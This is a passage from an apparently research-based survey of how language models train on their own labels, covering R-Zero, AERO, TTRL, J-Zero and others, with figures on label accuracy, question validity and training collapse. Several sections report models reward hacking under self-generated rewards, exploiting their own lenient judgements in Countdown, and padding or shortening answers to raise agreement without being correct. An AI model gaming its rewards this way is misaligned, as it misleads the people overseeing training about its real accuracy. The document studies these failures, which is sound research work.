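EasyRL first trains the model on the easy problems with their true answers. The model then answers each hard problem twice. If the two answers agree, that answer becomes the label. If they differ but the model's uncertainty is low enough, it may reconsider its answers and choose one. The improved model tries the remaining problems again in the next iteration.

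The share of correct labels on the hard problems rose steadily over three iterations, and so did the rate at which the model's answers agreed. The problems EasyRL selected got harder over the same period, and in the third iteration their average difficulty was 7.0 for the smaller model and 7.4 for the larger one, compared with 6.9 for all the hard problems. Yu, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended with an average of 50.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, slightly above the 49.5% it reached when trained on true answers to all 20,000 problems.

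This is good evidence that agreement and correctness can rise together, but weaker evidence for using self-made labels alone, because the 2,000 true answers stay in the training data at every iteration. Arazo and colleagues' image classifiers also depended on a steady supply of correct labels. Leaving out the initial training on true answers lowered EasyRL's final average by 2.0 points with the smaller model and 3.5 with the larger one.

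In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) checked a different kind of label. Many of their tasks, such as creative writing, have no single correct answer, so a third model, the judge, scores the solver's responses. The judge also trains during the loop, on pairs of responses. The program labels which response in each pair should be better based on how they were made, without consulting the judge.

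One set of labels is based on the assumption that the solver answers better than the proposer, which has practised only writing hard tasks. The other set covers tasks that the proposer has split into parts. The solver answers each part, the proposer combines the results, and the combined response is labelled better than the solver's direct one. After each of ten iterations, Chu and colleagues asked an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, which response in each pair was better. They showed it every pair in both orders and dropped ties.

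| Response labelled as better | Outside judge agreed at first | Outside judge agreed later |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's response over proposer's | 87.9% | about 66% |
| Combined response over direct one | 21.1% | about 70–80% |

The second kind of label began less accurate than chance, which is 50% with two responses to choose from, and stayed below that level for three iterations. The labeling rule never changed, but the solver eventually became good enough at the parts for the combined response to win. Chu and colleagues attribute the decline in the first kind to harder tasks, on which both models struggle and their responses differ less in quality. J-Zero creates one pair of each kind for every task it sets aside, so the two kinds count equally in the overall share of labels that the outside judge accepted, which rose from roughly 55% to roughly 70%.

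J-Zero's benchmark scores improved through all ten iterations, while R-Zero's peaked at the second in the same comparison. But most of J-Zero's improvement doesn't depend on the self-made labels. Its judge began as an existing reward model, trained elsewhere to score responses. With this judge held fixed, the 4-billion-parameter solver still gained 7.8 points on tasks with checkable answers and 6.8 on open-ended ones. Training the judge on self-made labels added another 1.7 and 4.4 points, respectively. The outside check is also limited, because Claude Opus 4.8 gave only a preference, and a combined response may be longer and look more thorough without being more accurate.

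### Learning from labels that are partly wrong

The remaining argument is that training can tolerate the mistakes that even an improving model will make when labeling questions. *MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) reduces the risk from these mistakes by leaving the language model's parameters unchanged. The system answers each problem several times. When the answers mostly agree, it treats the common answer as correct and stores the reasoning steps as short, reusable instructions. It trains small classifiers on these cases to predict when each instruction is likely to help, then uses the instructions on problems where its answers disagree.

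On AIME 2024, GPT-4.1-mini scored 59.7% with plain majority voting and 66.4% with MILES. On MATH-500, the scores were 89.2% and 92.3%. Some of the confident answers were presumably wrong, but a wrong answer can only add a poor instruction or mislead a classifier.

MILES and EasyRL train on the questions where the model's answers agree most, the same questions that R-Zero's filter discards. This difference may explain some of the disagreement over self-made labels, since "training on majority labels" can mean using the best labels or deliberately excluding them.

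Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured the harm from imperfect labels more directly, by comparing them with perfect ones. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were a knight, both would be knights, and Ann's statement would be false, which is impossible for a knight. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. A program can generate any number of these puzzles, each with a single solution, and make them harder by adding people.

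In the simplest version of the method, a model writes several solutions and then judges each one repeatedly. A solution counts as good if at least a set share of the judgements, such as 60%, accept it, and as bad if at least that share reject it. The program discards the rest. Training makes the good solutions more probable relative to the bad ones. The comparison run uses the true solution, instead of the model's judgements, to sort good from bad. In a more elaborate version, the model revises solutions it has rejected, and the program pairs each rejected solution with a revision that the model accepts.

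Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, reached 52.8% accuracy with revision, close to the 53.6% it reached with true solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model started at 31.0% and reached 42.2% with revision, 44.8% with the best self-labelling method, and 53.3% with true solutions. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% in the simplest version. Qi and colleagues estimate that a model needs to solve about 30% of these puzzles at the start for its judgements to help more than they hurt.

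More rounds did not make up for the weaker labels. After one round of self-labelling, a second round raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 40.7% to 43.3% at best, while a second round with true solutions raised it to 53.2%. The model could evidently have learned much more from these puzzles, but its own judgements held it back. Qi and colleagues conclude that a model's internal feedback is not a general substitute for verified answers.

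Starting ability matters in the other studies too. Zuo and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 17 on the hardest, and one model that solved under 1% of the AIME problems gained nothing on them. Most of the favourable results come from a few rounds of training on tasks with short answers that a program can compare. J-Zero, the exception, ran for ten iterations on open-ended tasks, but it relied on a judge that had already learned its standards elsewhere.

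The source of the questions may matter more than any of this when testing loops like Dr. Zero's. People or a puzzle generator supplied the questions for TTRL, CoVerRL, EasyRL, MILES and the knights and knaves experiments, so no proposer could learn to favour questions on which the solver repeats a wrong label. Only RISE and J-Zero have a proposer, and both include a model's judgement of quality in the proposer's reward, which Dr. Zero does not.

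## The evidence that agreement loses touch with correctness

TTRL's gains came from training on small benchmarks. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained on far more questions and kept checking the rewards against the true answers. Zuo is also the first author of the paper that introduced TTRL.

### Agreement rises while reward accuracy falls

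Their main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The label for each problem was the majority vote of eight answers, and the known answers were used only for monitoring. A second run trained on the known answers instead.

Early in training, the model trained on majority labels matched or beat the other model on three sets of competition problems. Later, its agreement with its own labels kept rising while its reward accuracy and test scores fell. He et al. plot the fall but give no figures in the text. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, report a fall from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. These values are also the highest and lowest marks on the graph's scale, so they are approximate. At 64 problems per step, 260 steps is a little less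 than one pass through the data.

A reward accuracy of 0.48 is very poor. Giving every answer a reward of 0 would probably be more accurate, since a model this small almost certainly gets most of these problems wrong. Pan and colleagues saw a milder fall with the same base model.

He and colleagues tested whether badly chosen settings had caused the fall by varying four settings for each of five rewards that a model can compute from its own output. One is the majority vote, and the others measure in different ways how confident the model is in the words it produces. Nearly every combination eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. A reward called self-certainty was a partial exception. It stayed steady whether the model gave four or 32 answers per question, but it hardly improved the model.

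Taking more votes made the collapse come sooner. It came within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 with 16. Runs with eight or fewer did not collapse during the pass, although the main run, which used eight, still declined considerably. A larger vote gives a better estimate of the answer the model gives most often, but He and colleagues argue that it also pushes the model harder towards that answer.

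Similar reports go back to at least 2025. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, by Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), is among the earlier papers that He and colleagues cite as describing reward hacking and collapse under self-generated rewards. Gupta and Joshi list several more cases. In the most extreme, from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. However, this research covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

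### Why training concentrates the answers

A majority vote measures how concentrated a model's answers are. Training on the vote then concentrates them further, and He and colleagues work out how. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its currently most frequent answer. Suppose that training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the current model. The best possible result of one update is then

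$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

The formula multiplies the odds of the favourite answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is right. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% would reach 64% after one full update, 83% after two and 93% after three.

A real update covers only part of this distance, but $p$ still approaches 1 if the favourite never changes and every update makes some progress. He and colleagues checked this by training on four problems one at a time, with 1,024 answers at each step. On one problem, the favourite's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth, 91.1% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The share ended above 98% on all four problems. Their main runs had no penalty term, so for those runs the formula predicts the direction of training but not its speed.

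In another test, they trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding it for giving high probability to its own words. On 22 of them, the model became more certain of the answer it had preferred at the start, right or wrong. On the other three, training corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

Concentration can make a model better and its rewards worse at the same time. Take an invented set of problems on which the majority label is right 40% of the time, both early and late in training:

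| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a right label: answers matching it | 50% | 95% |
| Questions with a wrong label: answers matching it | 25% | 80% |
| Questions with a wrong label: answers that are right | 5% | 2% |
| Agreement over all questions | 35% | 86% |
| Solver truth over all questions | 23% | 39% |
| Reward accuracy over all questions | 82% | 51% |

Solver truth rises by 16 points because the model now nearly always gives the right answer on questions it used to get right half the time. Reward accuracy falls because the lucky hit depends on wrong answers being scattered, and they no longer are. Agreement rises by 51 points, about three times as much as solver truth.

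The average also doesn't show that right answers have become rarer on the questions with wrong labels, which leaves later training fewer of them to build on. Gupta and Joshi describe a real case from Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026). Across three models, majority-vote training lost 21.6% of problems and gained 0.7%, while the average single-attempt score stayed flat or rose.

However, concentration alone would make accuracy level off, not collapse. If the favourite answers in the example never changed, the model would reach 40% accuracy and stay there. Its accuracy can fall only if its favourite answers to some questions change from right to wrong.

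Another of He and colleagues' measurements implies that this does happen in the longer runs. They trained seven models on majority labels and recorded the step at which reward accuracy dropped below 1%. A right label gives every answer the correct reward, so reward accuracy can never be lower than label truth. Fewer than 1% of the labels were therefore right at that step. The first model reached it after 34 steps and the last after 383. The assumption that the favourite answer stays fixed held for problems trained one at a time, but it can't have held in these runs.

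The likely reason is that an update made for one problem also changes the answers to others. If a bad habit raises agreement on enough problems, it can spread to problems the model used to solve. He and colleagues saw some of these habits. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer tended to make answers very short, and rewarding the model's certainty about each word often led it to pad answers with repeated text. Both habits make the output more predictable without making it more correct.

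In their most extreme run, they had the model answer 1,024 problems eight times each, froze the labels, and made 1,024 updates without collecting new answers. Agreement reached 100%, while scores on all three competition sets dropped to zero. Training on such stale data is hard on any model, so the run is weak evidence of how fast ordinary training fails. But it does show that perfect agreement can't be used as a sign that training is going well.

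### R-Zero's labels, round by round

DAPO-17k is a fixed set of human-written problems. In R-Zero the proposer writes new ones every round, and Huang and colleagues had outside models check the labels on them. The first check covered 200 questions from each of three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The second used Gemini, a family of models from Google, and went on to a fourth round. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with a variant in which one set of parameters plays both proposer and solver:

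| Round | Labels correct, judged by GPT-4o | Labels correct, judged by Gemini | Labels correct, one shared model | Mathematics average, standard R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 63.4% | 48.06 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.6% | 48.44 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 32.6% | 49.07 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 33.8% | 46.52 |

With 200 questions a round, the 16-point fall in the GPT-4o column has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The level is much less certain, because the two checks differ by 14 points in the third round, either because the judges disagree or because they were given different questions. Either judge can be wrong, and one that makes more mistakes on harder questions would mark more correct labels as wrong in later rounds. Harder or invalid questions could also account for part of the fall.

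The figures do show that the loop's own signal would not have revealed the decline in label reliability. In every round, R-Zero's filter kept only questions with agreement between 30% and 70%. A label with five matching votes looked the same in the third round as in the first, although labels as a whole had become much less accurate.

The shared model did worse in every round. Its mathematics score peaked at 47.31 after the first round and had dropped to 43.89 by the fourth. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of overconfidence that arises when the same model both writes and answers the questions. Their explanation fits the worry about co-cheating, although they didn't measure whether the model made the same mistakes in both roles.

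They conclude, however, that falling label quality is not the main cause of the eventual drop in test scores, because the scores of their three model sizes began to fall at different levels of label accuracy. They report that the smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were still correct, and the largest at 48.8%. They suggest that training only on self-made data may instead do damage by reducing the variety of the model's output or amplifying its biases.

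This argument depends on which round one counts. The figures of 70.6% and 48.8% belong to each model's best round, just before its score fell. If each figure describes the labels that the model trained on in that round, which seems the natural reading, the round in which the score first dropped is the more relevant one:

| Model size (parameters) | Labels correct in the best round | Labels correct in the round when the score first fell |
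|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| 4 billion | 48.8% | 42.2% |

The spread shrinks from about 22 points to 11. There is still no single threshold, and no reason to expect one, since a stronger model may learn more from the labels that remain correct. The smallest model's first fall, from 27.39 to 27.15, could be noise. These numbers can't show what causes the decline, because the labels, questions and models all change together.

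### Removing the wrong labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, changed the labels and left the rest of the training set-up alone. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on DAPO-17k in three ways:

1. The first run used the true answers as labels.
2. The second used majority labels from eight answers per problem.
3. The third also used majority labels, but the program compared each one with the true answer and gave the problem a weight of zero if the label was wrong.

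The second run's performance improved at first and then dropped sharply, after a steady decline in label truth. The third run stayed stable. Wang and colleagues present these results as curves and give no label-truth figures in the text. They report the same pattern with another model, Phi-4-mini, and on knights-and-knaves puzzles.

The third run is evidence that wrong labels helped cause the collapse, because removing them prevented it while most of the other possible causes remained. The model still trained on its own answers, took its labels from a vote, and became more certain of the answers it already favoured, so none of these was enough to cause the collapse. In this setting, the wrong labels were a necessary part of the cause. A decline in label accuracy couldn't show this by itself, since the labels might have got worse only because the model was already failing for another reason.

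But masking changes more than the labels. It removes the problems the model gets wrong most often, which are mostly the hard ones, so the model also has fewer problems to learn from at each step. A run that masked the same number of problems at random would have separated these effects.

A later comparison by Wang and colleagues adds a little evidence. They gave true labels to a random 20% of the problems and majority labels to the rest, and this run still collapsed. Training on the 20% alone, with the other problems masked, gave better results, which is hard to explain unless some of the majority labels did harm.

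Training can also collapse for reasons other than wrong labels. In some of the Phi-4-mini experiments, plain GRPO training tended to collapse when there was no penalty for moving away from the starting model, apparently even with true labels. The masking experiment also does not fully refute Huang and colleagues, because R-Zero writes its own questions. A loss of variety in those questions could harm it in a way that training on a fixed set of human-written problems would never show.

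Wang and colleagues also studied which wrong labels do the most damage. For one question, they compute the advantages of all the answers twice, once with the majority label and once with the true answer, and measure the distance $d$ between the two lists. If the $G$ answers affect the model's parameters equally strongly and independently of one another, the cosine of the angle between the two resulting updates is

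$$\cos\theta = 1 - \frac{d^2}{2G}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the wrong label pushes the model in the same direction as the true one, and −1 means that it pushes in exactly the opposite direction. Suppose that $m$ answers match a wrong label and $c$ answers are right. The formula then reduces to

$$\cos\theta = -\sqrt{\frac{m\,c}{(G-m)(G-c)}}$$

With eight answers, of which one is right, the result depends on how many of the others match the label:

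| Answers matching the wrong label | Reward accuracy on the question | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | −0.29 |
| 5 | 25% | −0.49 |
| 7 | 0% | −1.00 |

When half the rewards are lucky hits, the push against the right answer is weak. As the wrong answers converge, it gets stronger until it is the exact reverse of the push the true label would have produced. If all eight answers then become the same wrong one, every advantage is zero. The label does no further harm on that question, but the reward can't correct the mistake.

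Experiments by Wang and colleagues support this. They replaced a limited number of wrong labels with true ones. The collapse was much milder when they chose the labels with the largest $d$, but training still collapsed when they chose the same number at random from the wrong labels or by the model's uncertainty. This suggests that the share of wrong labels is a poor guide to the risk of collapse unless we also measure how strongly the model's answers agree with them.

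### Where self-made labels still work

None of this cancels the early gains. Wang and colleagues report average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, which seem to come from the best point in each run and so leave out the collapse:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Majority labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.89 | 23.18 | 26.69 |
| 4 billion | 14.72 | 32.03 | 41.14 |
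| 8 billion | 25.39 | 36.52 | 44.59 |

Training on majority labels produced between 58% and 70% of the improvement that training on true labels did. Stopping before correctness declines can preserve that improvement, but knowing when to stop requires a measure of correctness from outside the training loop, because agreement is still rising when the decline begins.

Training on majority labels works much worse when the model starts out weak. The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 0.81% of knights-and-knaves puzzles before training, 3.60% after training on majority labels and 20.85% after training on true ones. It started far below the threshold of about 30% that Qi and colleagues estimated for such puzzles.

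The number of training problems also matters. He et al. trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO-17k. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, agreement rose and reward accuracy fell as usual. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds each. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved only about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512, apparently because it had settled its answers to those few problems without changing much else.

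This supports the original use of TTRL on small test sets. He et al. tried it with 40 competition problems, and the model improved on those and on another set without collapsing. The favourable results for TTRL are therefore compatible with the collapse on DAPO-17k. A loop like Dr. Zero's or R-Zero's, which adds new questions every round, resembles the larger DAPO-17k case.

He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which the initial majority answers were all wrong, and it still improved on AIME 2024. Nearly every label was false, so the improvement can't have come from learning correct answers. It may reflect a general gain from more decisive output. A small number of wrong labels is evidently not always harmful, but the result also means that a better test score doesn't show the training labels were correct, even when the training was short and stable.

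Self-made rewards also held up on a task where checking is much easier than solving. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target, so anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic. He and colleagues had two Qwen3 models judge their own solutions on 4,000 of these puzzles, many more problems than majority voting could handle on DAPO-17k. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the models began to exploit their own lenient judgements, then recovered and stayed above 0.5. The share of solutions that were actually correct rose throughout.

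## Do labels get worse, or do the questions get harder?

R-Zero's labels became less accurate in every round. But training also pushed its proposer towards questions that were difficult for the solver, so accuracy may have fallen because the questions got harder rather than because of drift.

*AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar fall. In AERO, one model writes problems in mathematics, physics and related fields, answers them and criticises the answers. Each round it writes 1,000 problems and answers each one 16 times. The program measures how scattered the answers are, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different), and keeps the problems that score between 0.3 and 0.7. For each one, it takes the two most frequent answers and has the model solve the problem twice more, assuming a different one of them is wrong each time. If both new attempts reach the same answer, that answer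 becomes the label. Otherwise the program drops the problem.

Gao and colleagues compared these labels with plain majority votes over five rounds, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The generated problems had no answer key, so they used the answers of another model, DeepSeek-R1, as the reference:

| Round | Majority labels correct | Labels correct after re-solving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.00% | 72.27% |
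| 2 | 62.32% | 74.97% |
| 3 | 44.53% | 64.53% |
| 4 | 43.28% | 61.04% |
| 5 | 35.06% | 50.91% |

They call the decline "a natural consequence" of the move to harder problems. The model's average score on nine fixed benchmarks supports this explanation. It rose from 45.7 to a peak of 48.5, which makes a general loss of skill unlikely.

Other details fit the idea that the problems got harder less well. In round 2, the majority labels lost almost 8 points while the re-solved labels gained almost 3, although harder problems should have lowered both. Re-solving drops the problems on which the two new attempts disagree, however, so its scores may come from an easier set. The filter also limits how much the answers to a problem can vary, and the majority labels probably come from problems that passed it. If so, agreement was broadly similar in rounds 1 and 5, but the most frequent answer was right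 only half as often in round 5.

Gao and colleagues do measure difficulty, but with the same scatter score. The share of problems in the middle band rose from 47.5% to 70.9%, and the share above it, which they consider too hard for the model, fell. The model may have improved. But a model that repeats one mistake 16 times gets the same score as one that is right 16 times, so the change could also have come from its wrong answers becoming less varied.

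### Separating harder questions from worse labelling

An auditor can separate the two causes by sorting the questions by difficulty and checking the labels at each level. Take an invented loop that at first labels 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly:

| Stage | Easy / hard questions | Easy labels correct | Hard labels correct | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% / 30% | 90% | 50% | 78% |
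| Late, same skill | 30% / 70% | 90% | 50% | 62% |
| Late, less skill | 30% / 70% | 90% | 40% | 55% |

In the second row, the solver is no worse than before, but the total is 16 points lower because most of the questions are now hard. If the solver also gets worse at hard questions, the total drops by another 7 points, and only those 7 points are drift.

In general, let $w_k$ be the share of questions at difficulty level $k$ and $a_k$ the share of labels at that level that are correct, with primes for the later round. The change in the total is then

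$$T' - T = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,a_k \;+\; \sum_k w'_k\,(a'_k - a_k)$$

where the first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the effect of decay.

The split depends on the order of the calculation. If we apply the drop in labelling accuracy first, while only 30% of the questions are hard, the total falls by 3 points to 75%, and the change in the mix accounts for the other 20 points. Both versions are correct, but they differ because a loss of accuracy on hard questions lowers the total more when there are more hard questions. The change in accuracy within each difficulty level doesn't depend on the order, and for hard questions it was a fall of 10 points.

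The difficulty levels also have to be narrow. Suppose that half of the late "hard" questions are very hard, and that a solver whose skill has not declined would label only 30% of those correctly. Its accuracy on "hard" questions would then be 40%, the same as in the last row.

### Measuring difficulty from outside the loop

To sort questions this way, an auditor needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't change as the solver trains. One option is to freeze a solver and give it questions from different stages of training. *π-Play* (2026) did this with another search agent that writes its own questions, testing 2,000 questions from each of three stages. A solver saved at step 50 scored 57.1 on questions from step 50 and 45.1 on questions from step 150.

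The solver hadn't changed, so the questions or their answers had. When a solver is scored against the loop's own labels, bad labels lower the score just as hard questions do. Programming tasks avoid this problem because running the code determines the correct answer. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) took 800 questions from different points in Absolute Zero's training and had two fixed models answer each one eight times. The later questions were harder, so a proposer can learn to write harder questions.

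Another option is to have an outside model rate how difficult the questions are. In *V-Zero* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model rated self-written questions about images on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, and the ratings rose with training. This method needs no reference answers, but the ratings may reflect how difficult a question looks, and an unanswerable question may look very difficult.

Difficulty is clearest when it is built into the task. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trains models on tasks whose instances grow by a known amount each round. On a task about the longest run in a sequence, the share of correct labels fell from 87.1% to 54.9% as the instances grew, when the model answered each one directly. But the audit in each round covered only the newly added size, so these figures can't show whether the later models still labelled the earlier sizes as well as before.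 Even an exact measure of difficulty is of little help here unless the same level is checked in more than one round.

An ordinary frozen model may be good enough to measure how hard questions are. In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) trained a proposer to write questions that a fixed solver would answer correctly 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. When they gave the questions to several other solvers, all of them did worse as the intended difficulty increased. The order of the three groups was therefore the same for every solver, even if a given question was harder for some than for others.

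Labels can become more accurate even as questions get harder. Yu and colleagues saw this in EasyRL, though with the help of true answers, which R-Zero lacks.

### Every proposer against every solver

Fan and colleagues also ran the most direct test of R-Zero. They repeated its training, saved the proposer and the solver from each round, and had the solvers answer questions from the different proposers. DeepSeek-3.2, an outside model, supplied the reference answers.

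The results form a grid with a row for each proposer and a column for each solver. The questions stay the same along a row, so a fall in accuracy means that a later solver is worse at them. The solver stays the same down a column, so a fall means that the later questions are harder or have less reliable reference answers. If R-Zero worked as intended, accuracy would rise along every row and fall down every column.

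Question difficulty neither rose nor fell consistently. The third proposer's questions were harder than the earlier ones, but the fourth proposer's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. An auditor who assumed that later rounds had harder questions would have been wrong about the fourth round. In the original R-Zero experiments, labels were less accurate in the fourth round than in the third. If the fourth-round questions were easier there too, difficulty can't explain that drop, but difficulty may well have changed differently in a separate run.

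The rows were also uneven, meaning some later solvers did worse than earlier ones on the same questions. That is a real loss of skill, though it may be small. Fan and colleagues don't discuss its size or say how many questions each cell of the grid contains, so some of the unevenness could be noise.

They also observe that accuracy averaged about 0.443 on the diagonal of the grid, below the proposer's reward target of one half. This is weaker evidence of instability than they suggest. The target is for half of the answers to match the majority answer, and if some majority answers are wrong, accuracy should be below one half even in a stable loop.

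Their explanation for the uneven difficulty is that the proposer trains against a solver that is about to change. In their simplified model, a solver of ability $\phi$ answers a question of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability

$$\sigma(\phi - \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\phi - \tau)}}$$

and the proposer earns most when this probability is one half. Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.3. The solver succeeds about 43% of the time, so the reward pushes the proposer towards easier questions. The solver then trains and reaches an ability of 0.5. It now succeeds on the old questions about 55% of the time, so the proposer should have moved towards harder ones. Fan and colleagues prove that in this situation a small step that improves the current reward always lowers the next one. The model assumes that success means a correct answer, so it describes swings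 in difficulty and doesn't cover wrong labels.

*VisPlay* (2025), which trains on self-written questions about images, made a similar comparison and got a clearer result. The proposer from each round wrote questions about the same 200 images, and the solvers from all rounds answered them. Accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 44.0 to 49.0 with later solvers, while the estimated accuracy of new labels fell from 72% to 61%. A solver that improves on old questions is probably not getting worse at labelling in general, so harder questions seem to explain most of the fall. But using the same images doesn't guarantee that the later questions had correct answers.

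### Questions with no correct answer

The question "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20 and an area of 30. How long is its longer side?" has no correct answer, because the two sides must add up to 10 and a rectangle with such sides has an area of at most 25. A solver that loses a minus sign in the quadratic formula will still get $5+\sqrt{5}$. If four out of ten attempts make this mistake and the rest give various other numbers, R-Zero treats the question as suitably difficult and trains the solver with $5+\sqrt{5}$ as the label.

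A label like this is wrong even if the solver has lost no skill, and the question isn't hard in any useful sense. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that such questions had become the majority in R-Zero. They had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judge whether 200 random questions from each of five rounds were valid, meaning clear, consistent and solvable. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

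The agreement filter made matters worse. Only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions it kept were valid, which would match 34 out of 123. These shares imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass the filter. The filter requires some disagreement among attempts, so it removes the many valid questions that are easy enough for nearly all attempts to agree on. Invalid questions tend to pass because they tend to split the attempts.

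The proposer's reward has the same bias, because it is also higher when answers are split. In their work on image questions, Xu and colleagues warned that a proposer rewarded only for difficulty may turn to "pseudo-difficult but meaningless questions".

Li and colleagues also sorted 1,317 invalid questions from R-Zero's training sets by what was wrong with them:

| Fault | Share of invalid questions |
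|---|---|
| Contradictory conditions | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguous wording | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Badly formed | 5.5% |
| Other | 0.5% |

Invalid questions limit the share of labels that can be correct. If only 27.64% of the training questions have a correct answer, even a perfect solver could label no more than 27.64% of them correctly. The audits of R-Zero and AERO described so far used an outside model to answer every question, and neither reports removing the invalid ones first. Some of the fall that Gao and colleagues attribute to difficulty may therefore come from questions that no model could have answered.

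To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second, keeping the subject and changing the difficulty as little as possible. The two models scored about the same early in training, but their scores later diverged. The model trained on the repaired set finished with an average of 49.91 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the one trained on the original set. The model had averaged 46.17 before training, so the original set had raised its score by only 0.37 points by the end.

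This is better evidence than the audit alone, because the two sets shared most of their questions. But it doesn't separate the harm done by 507 bad questions from the benefit of 507 good ones. A third run on only the 766 valid questions would have separated them. The repairs also came from a much stronger model, which may have made the questions more instructive as well as making them solvable.

The two authors' groups that blame difficulty could fairly object that invalid questions are only part of the story, and a longer run of R-Zero suggests that they are right. Li and colleagues continued the training for ten rounds and checked the majority answers on valid questions alone. In the tenth round, 49.0% of the questions were valid, and R-Zero's majority answer was correct on only 2.06% of those. Two correct answers out of 97 would give that figure. (Missing answers and unresolved cases count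 as wrong, so part of the failure may be in producing a readable answer.)

By then the solver had clearly lost skill. Its average on the seven benchmarks had fallen from a peak of 49.10 in the third round to 34.60, more than 11 points below the untrained model. The benchmarks don't change between rounds, so harder self-written questions could lower the average only if training on them had damaged the solver.

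The kind of question had changed too. Three types of exercise made up 59.5% of a sample of fifth-round questions that had passed the filter. Label accuracy in that round therefore depended heavily on how well the solver handled those types, and comparing it with first-round accuracy would be misleading even if the average difficulty were the same.

Li and colleagues then built a modified loop, R-Quest, which trains the solver to reject invalid questions and withholds reward for repetitive ones. R-Quest declined mildly over ten rounds without the repetition check, but stayed above the untrained model. When the validity feedback was removed instead, it collapsed in the later rounds. This suggests that invalid questions contributed to the solver's loss of skill as well as to the low label accuracy. The three explanations aren't independent, because bad questions in one round can produce a worse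 solver in the next.

### Whether difficulty can explain shared mistakes

Chen and colleagues object that harder questions can't explain growing agreement on the same error. The Dr. Zero figures support this objection, at least if "harder" just means that wrong labels became more common.

More wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because the solver also became more likely to repeat a wrong label. With the smaller model, false agreement was 0.4% in the first round. Lost credit fell over the run to 2.0%, so it must have started higher. Both errors involve a wrong label, so more than 2.4% of the first-round pairs had one, and the solver repeated at most about 17% of those labels. In the third round it repeated 24%. For the larger model, the same calculation gives at most about 11% in the first round, compared with 33% in the third. The real increases were probably bigger, since the calculation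 leaves out first-round pairs in which the label and the answer were wrong in different ways.

Common misconceptions could make two copies of the same base model more alike. Both may make a mistake that neither learned from the other, as with the zeros at the end of 100!, and the proposer could gradually find more questions that lead to shared mistakes.

Chen and colleagues concede that shared pretraining can lead to correlated errors. They recommend reporting task difficulty alongside false agreement, but they don't report how difficult their own questions were in each round.

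If a mistake came from the base model, a solver that has never trained on labels from that document should make it too. In the replay experiment, where the questions and labels stayed the same, such solvers rarely repeated the wrong labels. The base model's misconceptions can therefore explain only a small part of the shared errors on those questions.

R-Zero and AERO have no source documents to withhold, so nobody can run quite the same test on them. Misconceptions may also matter more in these systems, because a majority vote turns the most common mistake into the label. Some filters even favour such mistakes. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a loop that keeps a question only if the leading answer is clearly ahead of the runner-up. This removes questions with scattered wrong answers but keeps those with one popular wrong answer, and the paper acknowledges that a shared error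 can pass the filter.

A simpler check would be to give the mislabelled questions to the untrained base model and see whether it already favours the same wrong answers. If it does, the proposer's questions have exposed a weakness the model already had. Otherwise, the solver probably learned the mistake in training. Neither the R-Zero audit by Huang and colleagues nor the one by Gao and colleagues includes this comparison.

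## What a source document can and cannot settle

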